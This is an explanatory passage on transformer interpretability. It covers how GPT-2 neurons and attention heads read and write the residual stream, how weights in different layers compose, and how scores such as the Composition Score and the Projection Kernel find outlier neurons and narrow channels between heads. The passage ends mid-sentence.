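# Outlier neurons and weight composition across layers in transformer language models

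## What does a neuron in a transformer read and write?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. The model stores what it learns in training in its weights, large matrices of numbers that then stay the same for every input text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the network's algorithm from these weights and from the numbers the model computes when it runs. Some of them study single neurons, the small units that contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights. A few neurons have weights that match those of some later part of the network unusually well.

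Much of the work on such neurons uses GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI published in 2019. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied replications of GPT-2. GPT-2 medium has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each, or 98,304 neurons in all. It is small by current standards, but its design is close enough to that of newer models to make it a good example.

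### The residual stream

GPT-2 is a decoder-only transformer, so the computation at each position can use earlier positions but not later ones. To process the last token of the text "The cat sat on the", the model first looks it up in the embedding matrix, which holds one vector of 1,024 numbers for each vocabulary entry. It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each token position.

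The residual stream then passes through 24 blocks. Each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer, and each layer adds a vector to the stream. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced vocabulary that the field still uses. A component "reads" from the residual stream when it multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, and "writes" when it adds a vector back. What an early layer writes stays in the stream unless a later component adds its negative, so a neuron in layer 3 can directly affect a component in layer 20.

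The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, since one could rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream without changing the model's behavior. Directions matter, and the dot product compares them by multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. It is large and positive when the vectors point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions.

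Before a component reads the stream, a step called LayerNorm centres and rescales it:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The component therefore receives the direction of the centred stream but hardly any information about its length. Implementations also multiply each coordinate by a learned number and add another. Gurnee and colleagues fold these numbers into the next weight matrix, which doesn't change the model's output. The division is then the only part of the step that varies with the input. Most newer models use RMSNorm, a simpler variant that rescales without centring.

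### Attention heads

Attention heads carry information from one position to another. GPT-2 medium has 16 of them in each layer, working in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues show that one can treat each as an independent unit that adds its own output to the stream. Write $r_d$ for the (normalised) residual stream at the destination, the position that receives information, and $r_s$ for the stream at a source position. A head then computes

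$$q_d = W_Q r_d, \qquad k_s = W_K r_s, \qquad v_s = W_V r_s$$

$$A_{ds} = \text{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_d \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad o_d = W_O \sum_s A_{ds}\, v_s$$

The query $q_d$ and the key $k_s$ are vectors with $d_h$ entries (64 in GPT-2 medium). Their dot product is the attention score for that pair of positions. A mask removes all sources that come after the destination, and softmax turns the remaining scores into attention weights $A_{ds}$. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head takes information from. The head averages the value vectors $v_s$ using the attention weights, and $W_O$ maps the average back to the 1,024 dimensions of the stream, so $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information the head moves.

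Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are always positive and sum to one, so a head can't give zero attention to everything, even when no earlier token is useful.

Attention heads very often attend to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Since nothing precedes that token, the residual stream at its position is identical for every prompt, and a head attending to it retrieves a constant vector that carries no information about the text.

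### MLP layers and their neurons

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Given the normalised stream $x$, its output is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $b_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{out}}$ are learned constants (biases) and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. In GPT-2 medium $W_{\text{in}}$ has 4,096 rows, one for each neuron. A matrix times a vector is a weighted sum of the matrix's columns, so the same formula splits into one term per neuron:

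$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j\, w_{\text{out}}^{j} + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad a_j = \sigma(w_{\text{in}}^{j} \cdot x + b_{\text{in}}^{j})$$

Neuron $j$ takes the dot product of the residual stream with its input weights $w_{\text{in}}^j$, adds its bias and applies $\sigma$ to get a single number, the activation $a_j$. It then multiplies its output weights $w_{\text{out}}^j$ by $a_j$ and adds the result to the residual stream. The output weights are the same for every token, so only $a_j$ changes what the neuron writes.

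In a toy example with a three-dimensional stream, a neuron has input weights (1, 0, −1), bias −1 and output weights (0, 0.5, 0). If the stream is (3, 1, 0), the sum before the nonlinearity is 3 − 1 = 2, the activation is about 1.95, and the neuron adds about (0, 0.98, 0) to the stream. If the stream is (0, 1, 1), the sum is −2, the activation is about −0.05, and the neuron adds almost nothing.

Those activations come from GELU, the nonlinearity in GPT-2, which is $\sigma(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. GELU is close to $z$ for large positive $z$ and close to zero for large negative $z$, and in between it dips to about −0.17. A GELU neuron can therefore add a lot of its output vector but subtract only a little. The dip still matters, though. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that the grammar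 of models with smooth nonlinearities of this kind got sharply worse when only the negative inputs to the nonlinearity were set to zero, in a small and specially chosen set of neurons.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Researchers add steering vectors to the residual stream by hand to push a model's behaviour in some direction. A neuron also adds a vector to the residual stream, but its input weights control how much it adds.

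One reason to study individual neurons rather than arbitrary mixtures of them is that $\sigma$ acts on each neuron's number separately. Rotating the activations would therefore change the computation, unlike rotating the residual stream. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* calls coordinates that the architecture singles out like this a "privileged basis" and adds that such a basis need not be interpretable.

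### Gated neurons in current models

Newer models have mostly dropped GELU for a design called SwiGLU, as Sebastian Raschka's survey of open models, *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (updated April 2026), documents. A SwiGLU neuron has two input vectors instead of one. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write its activation, leaving out biases, as

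$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

Swish, or SiLU, is $z/(1+e^{-z})$, a curve much like GELU. The first factor works as a gate. When it is near zero, the neuron adds almost nothing, whatever the second factor is. When the gate is open, the second factor sets the size and sign of what the neuron adds.

| Gate input $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ | Linear input $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ | What the neuron does to the stream |
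|---|---|---|
| strongly positive | strongly positive | adds a large multiple of $w_{\text{out}}$ |
| strongly positive | strongly negative | subtracts a large multiple of $w_{\text{out}}$ |
| weakly negative | positive | subtracts some $w_{\text{out}}$, usually little |
| weakly negative | negative | adds some $w_{\text{out}}$, usually little |
| strongly negative | either sign | almost nothing |

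Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of its output vector is therefore arbitrary on its own, and to interpret the neuron from its weights, one has to know which sign the activation takes in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. One neuron there promotes the token "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate opens only when the activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. Someone who ignored the activation's sign would conclude from the weights that the neuron suppresses "John".

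Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a set of smaller MLPs (the experts) replaces each MLP layer and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, has 256 experts in each such layer and uses nine at a time. A neuron adds nothing at a token if the router doesn't pick its expert. Otherwise it works as in an ordinary MLP, with one activation and one fixed output vector.

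### From the stream to a prediction

After the last block, the model applies a final LayerNorm and multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each row's dot product with the normalised stream is that token's logit, its raw score. Softmax then turns the 50,257 logits into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(x))$$

The output probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes none of them. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies the ratio of that token's probability to any other token's by $e$, about 2.7.

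Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, is a standard measure of how spread out the prediction is. It is zero bits when one token has all the probability, and about 15.6 bits when all 50,257 tokens are equally likely. Entropy can rise as the model becomes less certain, even if the most likely token stays the same.

A neuron's output vector can affect the prediction in three ways. The unembedding reads it directly, since it is still part of the sum in the residual stream. Later attention heads and MLP layers may also read it and change what they write. Adding it also changes the length of the residual stream vector, and therefore the number by which LayerNorm divides the whole stream. Neurons in the last MLP layer have no later heads or MLP layers to act through, which makes them by far the easiest to study.

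### Circuits, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A circuit is a set of components and connections that carry out an identifiable computation. A well-known example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads work together to detect a repeated sequence and continue it. Nanda's glossary describes the term as "fairly fuzzy", because almost every part of a model contributes a little to almost everything, and where a circuit ends is partly a matter of judgement.

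For years, neurons seemed to be poor building blocks for circuits because so many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Because the angles are not exact, each feature interferes slightly with the others.

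GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neuron output vectors in a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions. At most 1,024 vectors can be mutually perpendicular in that space, so some of the output vectors must overlap. As of late 2026, researchers disagree about whether the neurons themselves are in superposition. Cammarata now holds that researchers misread their main evidence. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, arguing that having it everywhere would produce too much noise.

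### Why a few odd neurons are of interest

The most common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and look for what they share. The resulting explanation depends on the dataset, according to earlier work that Shone and Dunlap cite. An automated description of when their own "John" neuron fires does not mention John.

A neuron's output weights determine what it adds when it fires, so establishing this doesn't require a sample of text. If the output vector points strongly along a direction that some later component reads, that connection exists on every input, including ones nobody has tried. How much the model uses the connection still varies with the text, because the activation, the LayerNorm scale and the contributions of other components all change.

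Gurnee and colleagues took this approach in the second half of their study, comparing neurons' output weights with the weights of the components that read those outputs. They found what they call "consistent outliers", a small number of neurons with an exceptionally strong or weak match to one component. They describe these as "very simple circuits", the simplest of which consist of one neuron and the one component it acts on.

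## How do weights in different layers combine?

Since every component adds its output to the same residual stream, a later component reads a sum of everything that came before it. Leaving LayerNorm aside for the moment, the stream at some depth is

$$r = e + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_n$$

where $e$ is the embedding and each $o_i$ is the output of one earlier neuron or attention head (or a constant bias). A later component multiplies this sum by its reading weights $W_{\text{read}}$. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so

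$$W_{\text{read}}\,r = W_{\text{read}}\,e + W_{\text{read}}\,o_1 + W_{\text{read}}\,o_2 + \dots + W_{\text{read}}\,o_n$$

and every earlier component has a term of its own. For a neuron with activation $a$, the output is $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ and the term is $a\,(W_{\text{read}}\,w_{\text{out}})$. The part in brackets contains only weights, so it is the same for every text.

This bracket is the weight composition of the two components, and Elhage and colleagues call its entries virtual weights. The model behaves as if each entry were the weight of a direct connection from one unit to another, even when many layers lie between them, though these weights are not stored in the model's files.

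GPT-2 medium has 276 pairs of MLP layers, and each pair has 4,096 × 4,096 virtual weights between its neurons. The total is about 4.6 billion, more than ten times the model's 410 million actual parameters. All of these connections share a stream of 1,024 dimensions, where the neurons' output vectors have to overlap, so some virtual weights are likely to be accidental results of that overlap.

### From a neuron to the logits

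The simplest product is $W_U w_{\text{out}}$, the unembedding times a neuron's output weights. Each entry is the direct change in one vocabulary token's logit per unit of the neuron's activation.

A toy model has a three-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of three tokens (A, B and C) and no LayerNorm. One of its neurons has output weights (2, 0, 1) and an activation of 1, and all three tokens start out equally likely.

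| Token | Unembedding row | Logit effect | Effect minus the mean | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.33 | 26% |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | −1.67 | 3.5% |
| C | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 1.33 | 70.5% |

The mean effect is 5/3. Subtracting it from all three entries doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies every term in the softmax by $e^{-5/3}$, which cancels when softmax normalizes. Only the differences between entries affect the probabilities. C gains 1 relative to A, and A gains 2 relative to B.

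Token A's probability falls from 33% to 26%, even though its logit goes up by 2 and its effect is above the mean, because C gains much more. A large positive entry in $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ means the neuron raises a token's probability relative to tokens with smaller entries. Whether the token becomes more likely overall also depends on the probabilities the other tokens already had.

### From a neuron to later neurons and heads

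Between two neurons, the product is a single number, $w_{\text{in}}^{k} \cdot w_{\text{out}}^{j}$. If it is 0.3 and the earlier neuron $j$ has an activation of 2, neuron $j$ adds 0.6 to the sum that goes into neuron $k$'s nonlinearity at the same token position. If the product is negative, a positive activation of neuron $j$ lowers that sum. In newer models with gated neurons, each pair has two such numbers, one for the gate weights and one for the linear input weights.

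An attention head reads the stream through its query, key and value weights, so a neuron can affect it in three ways. When the neuron fires at the destination, it adds $a\,W_Q w_{\text{out}}$ to the head's query, which changes what the head attends to from there. When it fires at a source position, it adds $a\,W_K w_{\text{out}}$ to the key, which changes how much attention that position receives. It also adds $a\,W_V w_{\text{out}}$ to the value, which the head carries to every position that attends to the source.

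The query and key products are vectors of 64 numbers, and the effect of each depends on the vector it is multiplied with in the dot product. The query change $W_Q w_{\text{out}}$ raises the score of a source only if it points along that source's key. Keys usually vary with the text, but the BOS token's key is the same in every prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues could calculate a single number for each pair of neuron and head.

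### The QK and OV matrices

Elhage and colleagues simplify the head's formulas by multiplying its four weight matrices together in pairs:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The attention score between destination position $d$ and source position $s$ is then $r_d^\top W_{QK}\, r_s / \sqrt{d_h}$, and the head's output is $W_{OV} \sum_s A_{ds}\, r_s$. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it moves. In GPT-2 medium, both matrices are 1,024 × 1,024 but have rank at most 64, so a head can only read from and write to small subspaces of the residual stream.

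Computing attention with these large matrix products would be much slower than using their small factors. The products are useful for analysis because the factors are partly arbitrary. For example, doubling $W_V$ and halving $W_O$ changes both factors but leaves the OV matrix and the head's behavior the same.

In very small models, these products explain almost everything the model does. For a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues multiplied each head's weights by the embedding $W_E$ and the unembedding $W_U$. The product $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ is a table, with a row and a column for every token, that lists how attending to one token changes the logit of another. A matching table, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$, lists which tokens attend to which. Each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but the largest entries are easy to interpret, and many of them describe copying.

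The tables also explain some odd mistakes. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it determines where to attend separately from what to predict. Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind in the weights.

### Three kinds of composition between heads

Suppose an earlier head adds $o_d$ to the stream at the destination and $o_s$ at the source, and $r_d$ and $r_s$ now stand for the rest of the stream. With a prime marking the later head, and leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d_h}$, its attention score is

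$$(r_d + o_d)^\top W'_{QK}\,(r_s + o_s) = r_d^\top W'_{QK} r_s + o_d^\top W'_{QK} r_s + r_d^\top W'_{QK} o_s + o_d^\top W'_{QK} o_s$$

The term with only $o_d$ is the earlier head's effect through the query. The term with only $o_s$ is its effect through the key, and the final term needs both at once. Each $o$ is $W_{OV}$ times an average of what the earlier head attended to, so substituting it gives a product of weight matrices for each route:

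| Kind | Product | What the earlier head changes |
|---|---|---|
| Query composition | $W'^{\top}_{QK} W_{OV}$ | the later head's query, at the destination |
| Key composition | $W'_{QK} W_{OV}$ | the later head's keys, at the sources |
| Value composition | $W'_{OV} W_{OV}$ | the information that the later head moves |

The induction circuit relies on key composition. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry". At "Potter", a previous-token head writes into the residual stream that the previous token was "Harry". The induction head builds its keys from this information. At the second "Harry", its query matches the key at "Potter", so it attends there and copies "Potter" as its prediction. This works even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where statistics about which words normally go together don't help.

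Value composition is different because it creates what amounts to a new head. If two heads each attend one token back, together they move information two tokens. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head and suggest this could be why they often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back. GPT-2 medium has about 70,000 such pairs, though many may do nothing useful. In the two-layer model Elhage and colleagues studied, removing all effects of value composition barely changed the loss.

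### Preparing the weights

Analysing raw weights can lead to wrong conclusions, because many of them may have no effect on the model's output or may be rescaled by a neighbouring matrix. Gurnee and colleagues therefore first adjust the weights in a few standard ways that do not change the model's predictions.

The first step is the merging of LayerNorm's learned numbers into the next component's weights. With the multipliers in a vector $\gamma$ and the added numbers in $\beta$, the merged weights and biases are

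$$W_{\text{eff}} = W_{\text{in}}\,\text{diag}(\gamma), \qquad b_{\text{eff}} = b_{\text{in}} + W_{\text{in}}\,\beta$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.1 for some coordinate, a neuron that writes 5 there affects the later component that reads it only as much as a write of 0.5 would if $\gamma$ were 1. Multiplying the two sets of weights without including $\gamma$ would overstate the connection through that coordinate tenfold.

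LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the stream's coordinates, so adding the same number to every coordinate of an output vector has no effect on any component that reads the stream. Gurnee and colleagues remove this constant part by subtracting the mean from each neuron's output weights, and they do the same for each row of the reading weights.

In the toy example, the mean of the output weights (2, 0, 1) is 1, so the centred weights are (1, −1, 0) and the logit effects become 1, −1 and 1. If the toy model had a LayerNorm, the neuron would therefore favour tokens A and C equally, and the raw product would be wrong to put C ahead. Centring either the reading or the writing weights is enough to correct the product. Comparing angles requires centring both, because the part that has no effect would otherwise still add to the length of one of the vectors.

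The unembedding is centred differently. Its average row over the whole vocabulary adds the same amount to every logit, so one can subtract it from every row. The entries of $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ then have a mean of zero, as in the table's column of effects minus the mean.

Only some of these steps work for models with RMSNorm. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so the part of an output vector that is equal across all coordinates affects the input to later components, and removing it would change the model. Merging $\gamma$ and centring the unembedding over the vocabulary still work.

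### What the products leave out

Even with prepared weights, LayerNorm divides the stream by its standard deviation $s$, which differs across tokens and layers. The actual change in the logits is therefore closer to $a\,W_U w_{\text{out}}/s$. If $s$ is 2 at one token and 20 at another, the same activation has ten times the effect at the first. Elhage and colleagues treat the division as a changing weight on each path, and note that it makes paths through different layers hard to compare. The product $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ also leaves out the neuron's own effect on $s$.

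Nonlinearities are a bigger obstacle between neurons. A virtual weight describes how an earlier neuron changes a later neuron's input, but the effect on the later neuron's activation depends on the input's starting value. Raising the input from 1 to 2 increases a GELU activation by about 1.1, while raising it from −5 to −4 lowers the activation by about 0.0001. Attention heads are easier to handle. Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which one records all the attention patterns in one run and holds them fixed in another. In a model without MLPs (and ignoring LayerNorm), the logits are then an exactly linear function of the input tokens. The nonlinearity is confined to the softmax, where a small change to one score has little effect if another source already has nearly all the attention.

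A weight product also covers only the direct path. The output of a neuron in an early layer of GPT-2 medium passes about twenty more blocks before it reaches the unembedding, and any of them may amplify, transform or remove it. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons and heads remove earlier outputs by reading a direction and writing back its negative. $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ is therefore most informative for neurons near the end of the model.

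### Scoring a connection between two heads

Two neurons have one virtual weight between them, but two heads have a matrix for each kind of composition. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream, each matrix has almost 600,000 entries, so one has to reduce it to a single number to compare pairs of heads.

Elhage and colleagues used what later papers call the Composition Score:

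$$\text{CS}(W', W) = \frac{\lVert W' W \rVert_F}{\lVert W' \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For key composition, $W$ is the earlier head's OV matrix and $W'$ is the later head's QK matrix. The score is 0 if the later head reads nothing that the earlier one writes, and it can't exceed 1.

Even unrelated heads score above 0. Randomly rotating the earlier head's output directions gives an average squared score of $1/d$ for a stream of $d$ dimensions, so a typical chance score in GPT-2 Small is about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues allowed for this by subtracting the average score of random matrices with the same shapes.

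In the two-layer model, the score showed key composition between a previous-token head and the induction heads, as the theory predicts. However, the first published diagram was wrong because the software had reordered the matrices in the product to save time, which preserves eigenvalues but not Frobenius norms. The corrected diagram keeps the main connection and adds others. Two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit is less minimal than it first seemed.

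### Narrow channels in GPT-2 Small

The score did much worse in a real language model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tested it on GPT-2 Small, where Wang and colleagues had already mapped a circuit for completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice, inhibition heads pass this on, and mover heads then attend less to "John" and copy "Mary". The pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

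They then split each head's matrix into simpler pieces with the singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece reads one direction ($v_i$), scales the result by the singular value $s_i$ and writes one direction ($u_i$). It is much like a neuron without a nonlinearity, but it works between positions. Scoring the pieces separately revealed the connections. One of the 64 pieces of head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6), an inhibition head, scored five standard deviations above the average piece for its connection to mover head 9.9. The other inhibition heads also each had a single dominant piece. Duplicate-token head 3.0 connected to the inhibition heads by value composition through two of its pieces.

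The method failed for key composition. Merullo and colleagues tested it on a known pair, previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, and no piece stood out. So heads in the same model may communicate through one dimension in some cases and many in others.

The scores alone don't show that the model uses these channels, so Merullo and colleagues edited the weights. They set one singular value at a time to zero and measured how much more mover head 9.9 attended to the correct name than to the first mention of the repeated one. Deleting the top-scoring piece of an inhibition head generally cut this difference by 7–14%, though it had little effect for head 7.3. Keeping only the top-scoring pieces of the inhibition heads reduced the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the piece with the largest singular value in each head reduced it to 0.04. A piece's connection to the mover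 head therefore indicated its importance much better than its size did.

They also replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of the vector that its top-scoring piece writes. Multiples of one sign made the mover head attend less to the first name in the sentence, and multiples of the opposite sign made it attend less to the second, whatever the names were. The channel evidently carries a name's position rather than the name itself. Pieces from control heads had no such effect.

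These channels also help explain why GPT-2 Small gets worse at finding the missing item in a shopping list as the list gets longer. When Merullo and colleagues set three of the channels by hand, choosing values according to the position of the right answer, accuracy on lists of three objects rose from 64% to 86%. The three values define a three-dimensional space in which different regions correspond to different positions in the list. With nine or ten objects, these regions became small and began to break up.

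Most of these results start from a circuit that other researchers had found by running the model. To test discovery from weights alone, Merullo and colleagues searched for other heads strongly connected to mover head 9.9. The strongest connection was with head 8.3, which nobody had linked to head 9.9 before. In sentences with a noun followed by a verb, head 8.3 gave about 35% of its attention to the noun when the noun suited the verb (such as "book" and "reading") and about 5% otherwise. But steering with its main piece raised head 9.9's attention to the same tokens only from 9% to 12% on average, and not in every example. It is still unclear what head 8.3 does for head 9.9.

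The method is also harder to apply to most newer models, which use rotary position embeddings. These rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions, so a head's QK matrix changes with the distance between the two tokens. The OV matrix is unaffected, so the method still works for value composition. In Pythia-160M, a small model with rotary embeddings, Merullo and colleagues found an inhibition head that again acts mainly through one piece.

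### The Projection Kernel

A more recent measure, proposed by Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, uses the whole head but ignores the sizes of its weights. They argue that the Composition Score depends too much on the few directions with the largest singular values. The score weights the overlap between each direction one head writes and each direction another reads by the squares of both singular values.

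For example, suppose a head writes direction 1 with strength 10 and direction 2 with strength 1. A later head that reads direction 1 with strength 10 and direction 3 with strength 1 gets a Composition Score of 0.99. If the later head instead reads direction 2 with strength 10 and direction 3 with strength 1, the score is 0.10, even though the two heads still share exactly one direction.

The Projection Kernel compares only the subspaces, meaning the sets of directions that a head can write or read at all. To compare two subspaces $S$ and $S'$, one first finds the direction in each that comes closest to the other. The angle between these directions is the first principal angle, $\theta_1$. One then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already chosen, until there are $m$ angles, where $m$ is the dimension of the subspaces. The score is

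$$\text{PK}(S, S') = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The floor and a wall of a room meet in a line, so their principal angles are 0° and 90° and their score is 1. If two subspaces share some directions and are otherwise perpendicular, their score is the number of shared directions. In the example above, the score is 1 both times. For heads in GPT-2 Small, the score ranges from 0 to 64, and random subspaces average $64^2/768$, or about 5.3.

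Yamagiwa and colleagues computed both scores for all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later attention head in GPT-2 Small. Across all pairs, the two scores produced similar rankings, with rank correlations of 0.89 for query, 0.84 for key and 0.87 for value connections. Among pairs in the top 3% on either score, the correlations were −0.25, −0.11 and 0.19, respectively. Some of this drop comes from the selection, because excluding the many pairs that are low on both scores weakens almost any correlation. The disagreement is still serious for researchers looking for circuits, because they use the top-ranked pairs.

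Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the rankings by how well each one recovered 36 heads (out of 144) with known roles, mostly from the circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary. They combined precision and recall into one score, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would get roughly 0.25.

| Connection | Projection Kernel | Composition Score |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.446 | 0.227 |
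| Key | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Value | 0.289 | 0.215 |
| Average | 0.395 | 0.265 |

On average, the Composition Score was barely better than chance. The Projection Kernel was clearly better for queries and keys but weak for values, where two general-purpose similarity measures beat it with scores above 0.4. It also had the best average in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. These results all depend on heads from one well-studied task so, as Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge, a score could do badly here and still detect real connections that nobody has labelled. Their own score gives low values to some known connections, such as those from duplicate-token heads to the keys of an inhibition head.

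The Projection Kernel is also much less sensitive than the older Composition Score to how the weights are prepared. For each score, Yamagiwa and colleagues listed the 20 strongest connections of each type, 60 in all, before and after merging the LayerNorm parameters and centring the writing weights. On the Projection Kernel's list, 57 of the 60 connections remained, compared with 16 on the Composition Score's, only one of which was a query connection. This preparation doesn't change the model's output, so most of the Composition Score's top list reflected an arbitrary choice of how to write the weights down. Their main comparison in GPT-2 Small used the original weights, so the Composition Score might do better on prepared ones.

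TransformerLens, a widely used software library, used to prepare weights automatically when loading a model. Version 3, released in April 2026, added a new loader that does this only on request, and the developers removed the old loader in September. Anyone who repeats an older analysis with current software could therefore get a different list of connections without changing the method.

Using the new score, Yamagiwa and colleagues identified head 4.7 in GPT-2 Small as a hub, meaning that it reads directions many earlier heads write and writes directions many later heads read. They then ran the model and found that, in this head, each token attends almost entirely to itself. They can't yet separate what the head contributes from what the residual stream would carry forward anyway.

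The Projection Kernel is poorly suited to measuring the narrow channels that Merullo and colleagues found. If two heads communicate through a single direction, that direction adds at most 1 point out of 64 to their score, however strongly they use it. Because the kernel counts all directions equally, it suits heads that share much of their subspaces. Splitting a head into pieces works better when heads share only one or two dimensions. GPT-2 Small seems to have both kinds of connection.

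This choice doesn't matter for a pair of neurons, because each neuron reads from one direction and writes to one direction. The Composition Score is then the absolute value of the cosine between the earlier neuron's output weights and the later neuron's input weights. The Projection Kernel is the square of that cosine, so both scores rank pairs of neurons in the same order.

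## What makes a neuron an outlier, and do the same outliers recur?

The cosine between a neuron's output weights and a later component's weights is almost never exactly zero, so identifying an outlier requires knowing which values are normal for other neurons and which would occur by chance. A similar neuron in a separately trained model is further evidence, because an accident of one training run is unlikely to happen again in another.

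### Neurons, dimensions and weights

Researchers use the word "outlier" for at least three things in language models. An outlier neuron is one whose weight composition with some later component lies far outside the usual range. Minimal circuits of one neuron and one later component involve these neurons. An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the residual stream with extreme values. An outlier weight is a single entry that is far larger than the rest of its weight matrix.

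Outlier dimensions are easy to see in GPT-2. In a 2023 survey, *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, the AI safety company Conjecture found that values in the residual stream follow a bell curve except for a few extreme values. These occur in the same coordinates across tokens and blocks, and setting those coordinates to zero considerably changes the model's loss (its average prediction error). This is odd, since one could rotate the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour. Conjecture suggests a link with LayerNorm's learned parameters, which act on each coordinate separately and also have outliers.

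Conjecture found no outliers among the entries of GPT-2's ordinary weight matrices, although one could easily go unnoticed in a histogram of four million weights. A neuron can be an outlier without having any large individual weights. Suppose every entry of two vectors is either 1/32 or −1/32, and the signs agree in 768 of 1,024 places. Their cosine is then (768 − 256)/1,024 = 0.5, which is very large for vectors with this many dimensions, even though all the entries have the same magnitude.

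### Weight norm

The simplest statistic is the weight norm, the length of a neuron's weight vectors. It is informative because of weight decay, a training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In its simplest form, training then minimises

$$L(w) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. At a minimum the two terms balance, so $\nabla L = -2\lambda w$. Lengthening the neuron's weights by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ would therefore reduce the loss by about $2\lambda\varepsilon\lVert w \rVert^2$. If one neuron's weights are three times as long as another's, the same percentage increase must reduce the loss nine times as much. Otherwise weight decay would have shrunk them.

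A large norm doesn't make a neuron interesting. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of the neurons with the largest norms in GPT-2 medium fired on the BOS token. The neuron with the 15th largest norm was an entropy neuron, which changes how confident the model is.

Norms also depend on the layer. Conjecture found that the norms of the matrices that write to the residual stream grow with depth in GPT-2 small and medium, so a ranking across the whole model would favour neurons in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues instead compare each neuron with others in its layer. A large norm may not help identify entropy neurons in newer models, since *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that those in Llama-3-8B have smaller norms than other neurons.

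### The shape of a neuron's effect on the vocabulary

Three more statistics describe a neuron's logit effects, $z = W_U w_{\text{out}}$. With mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the vocabulary, they are

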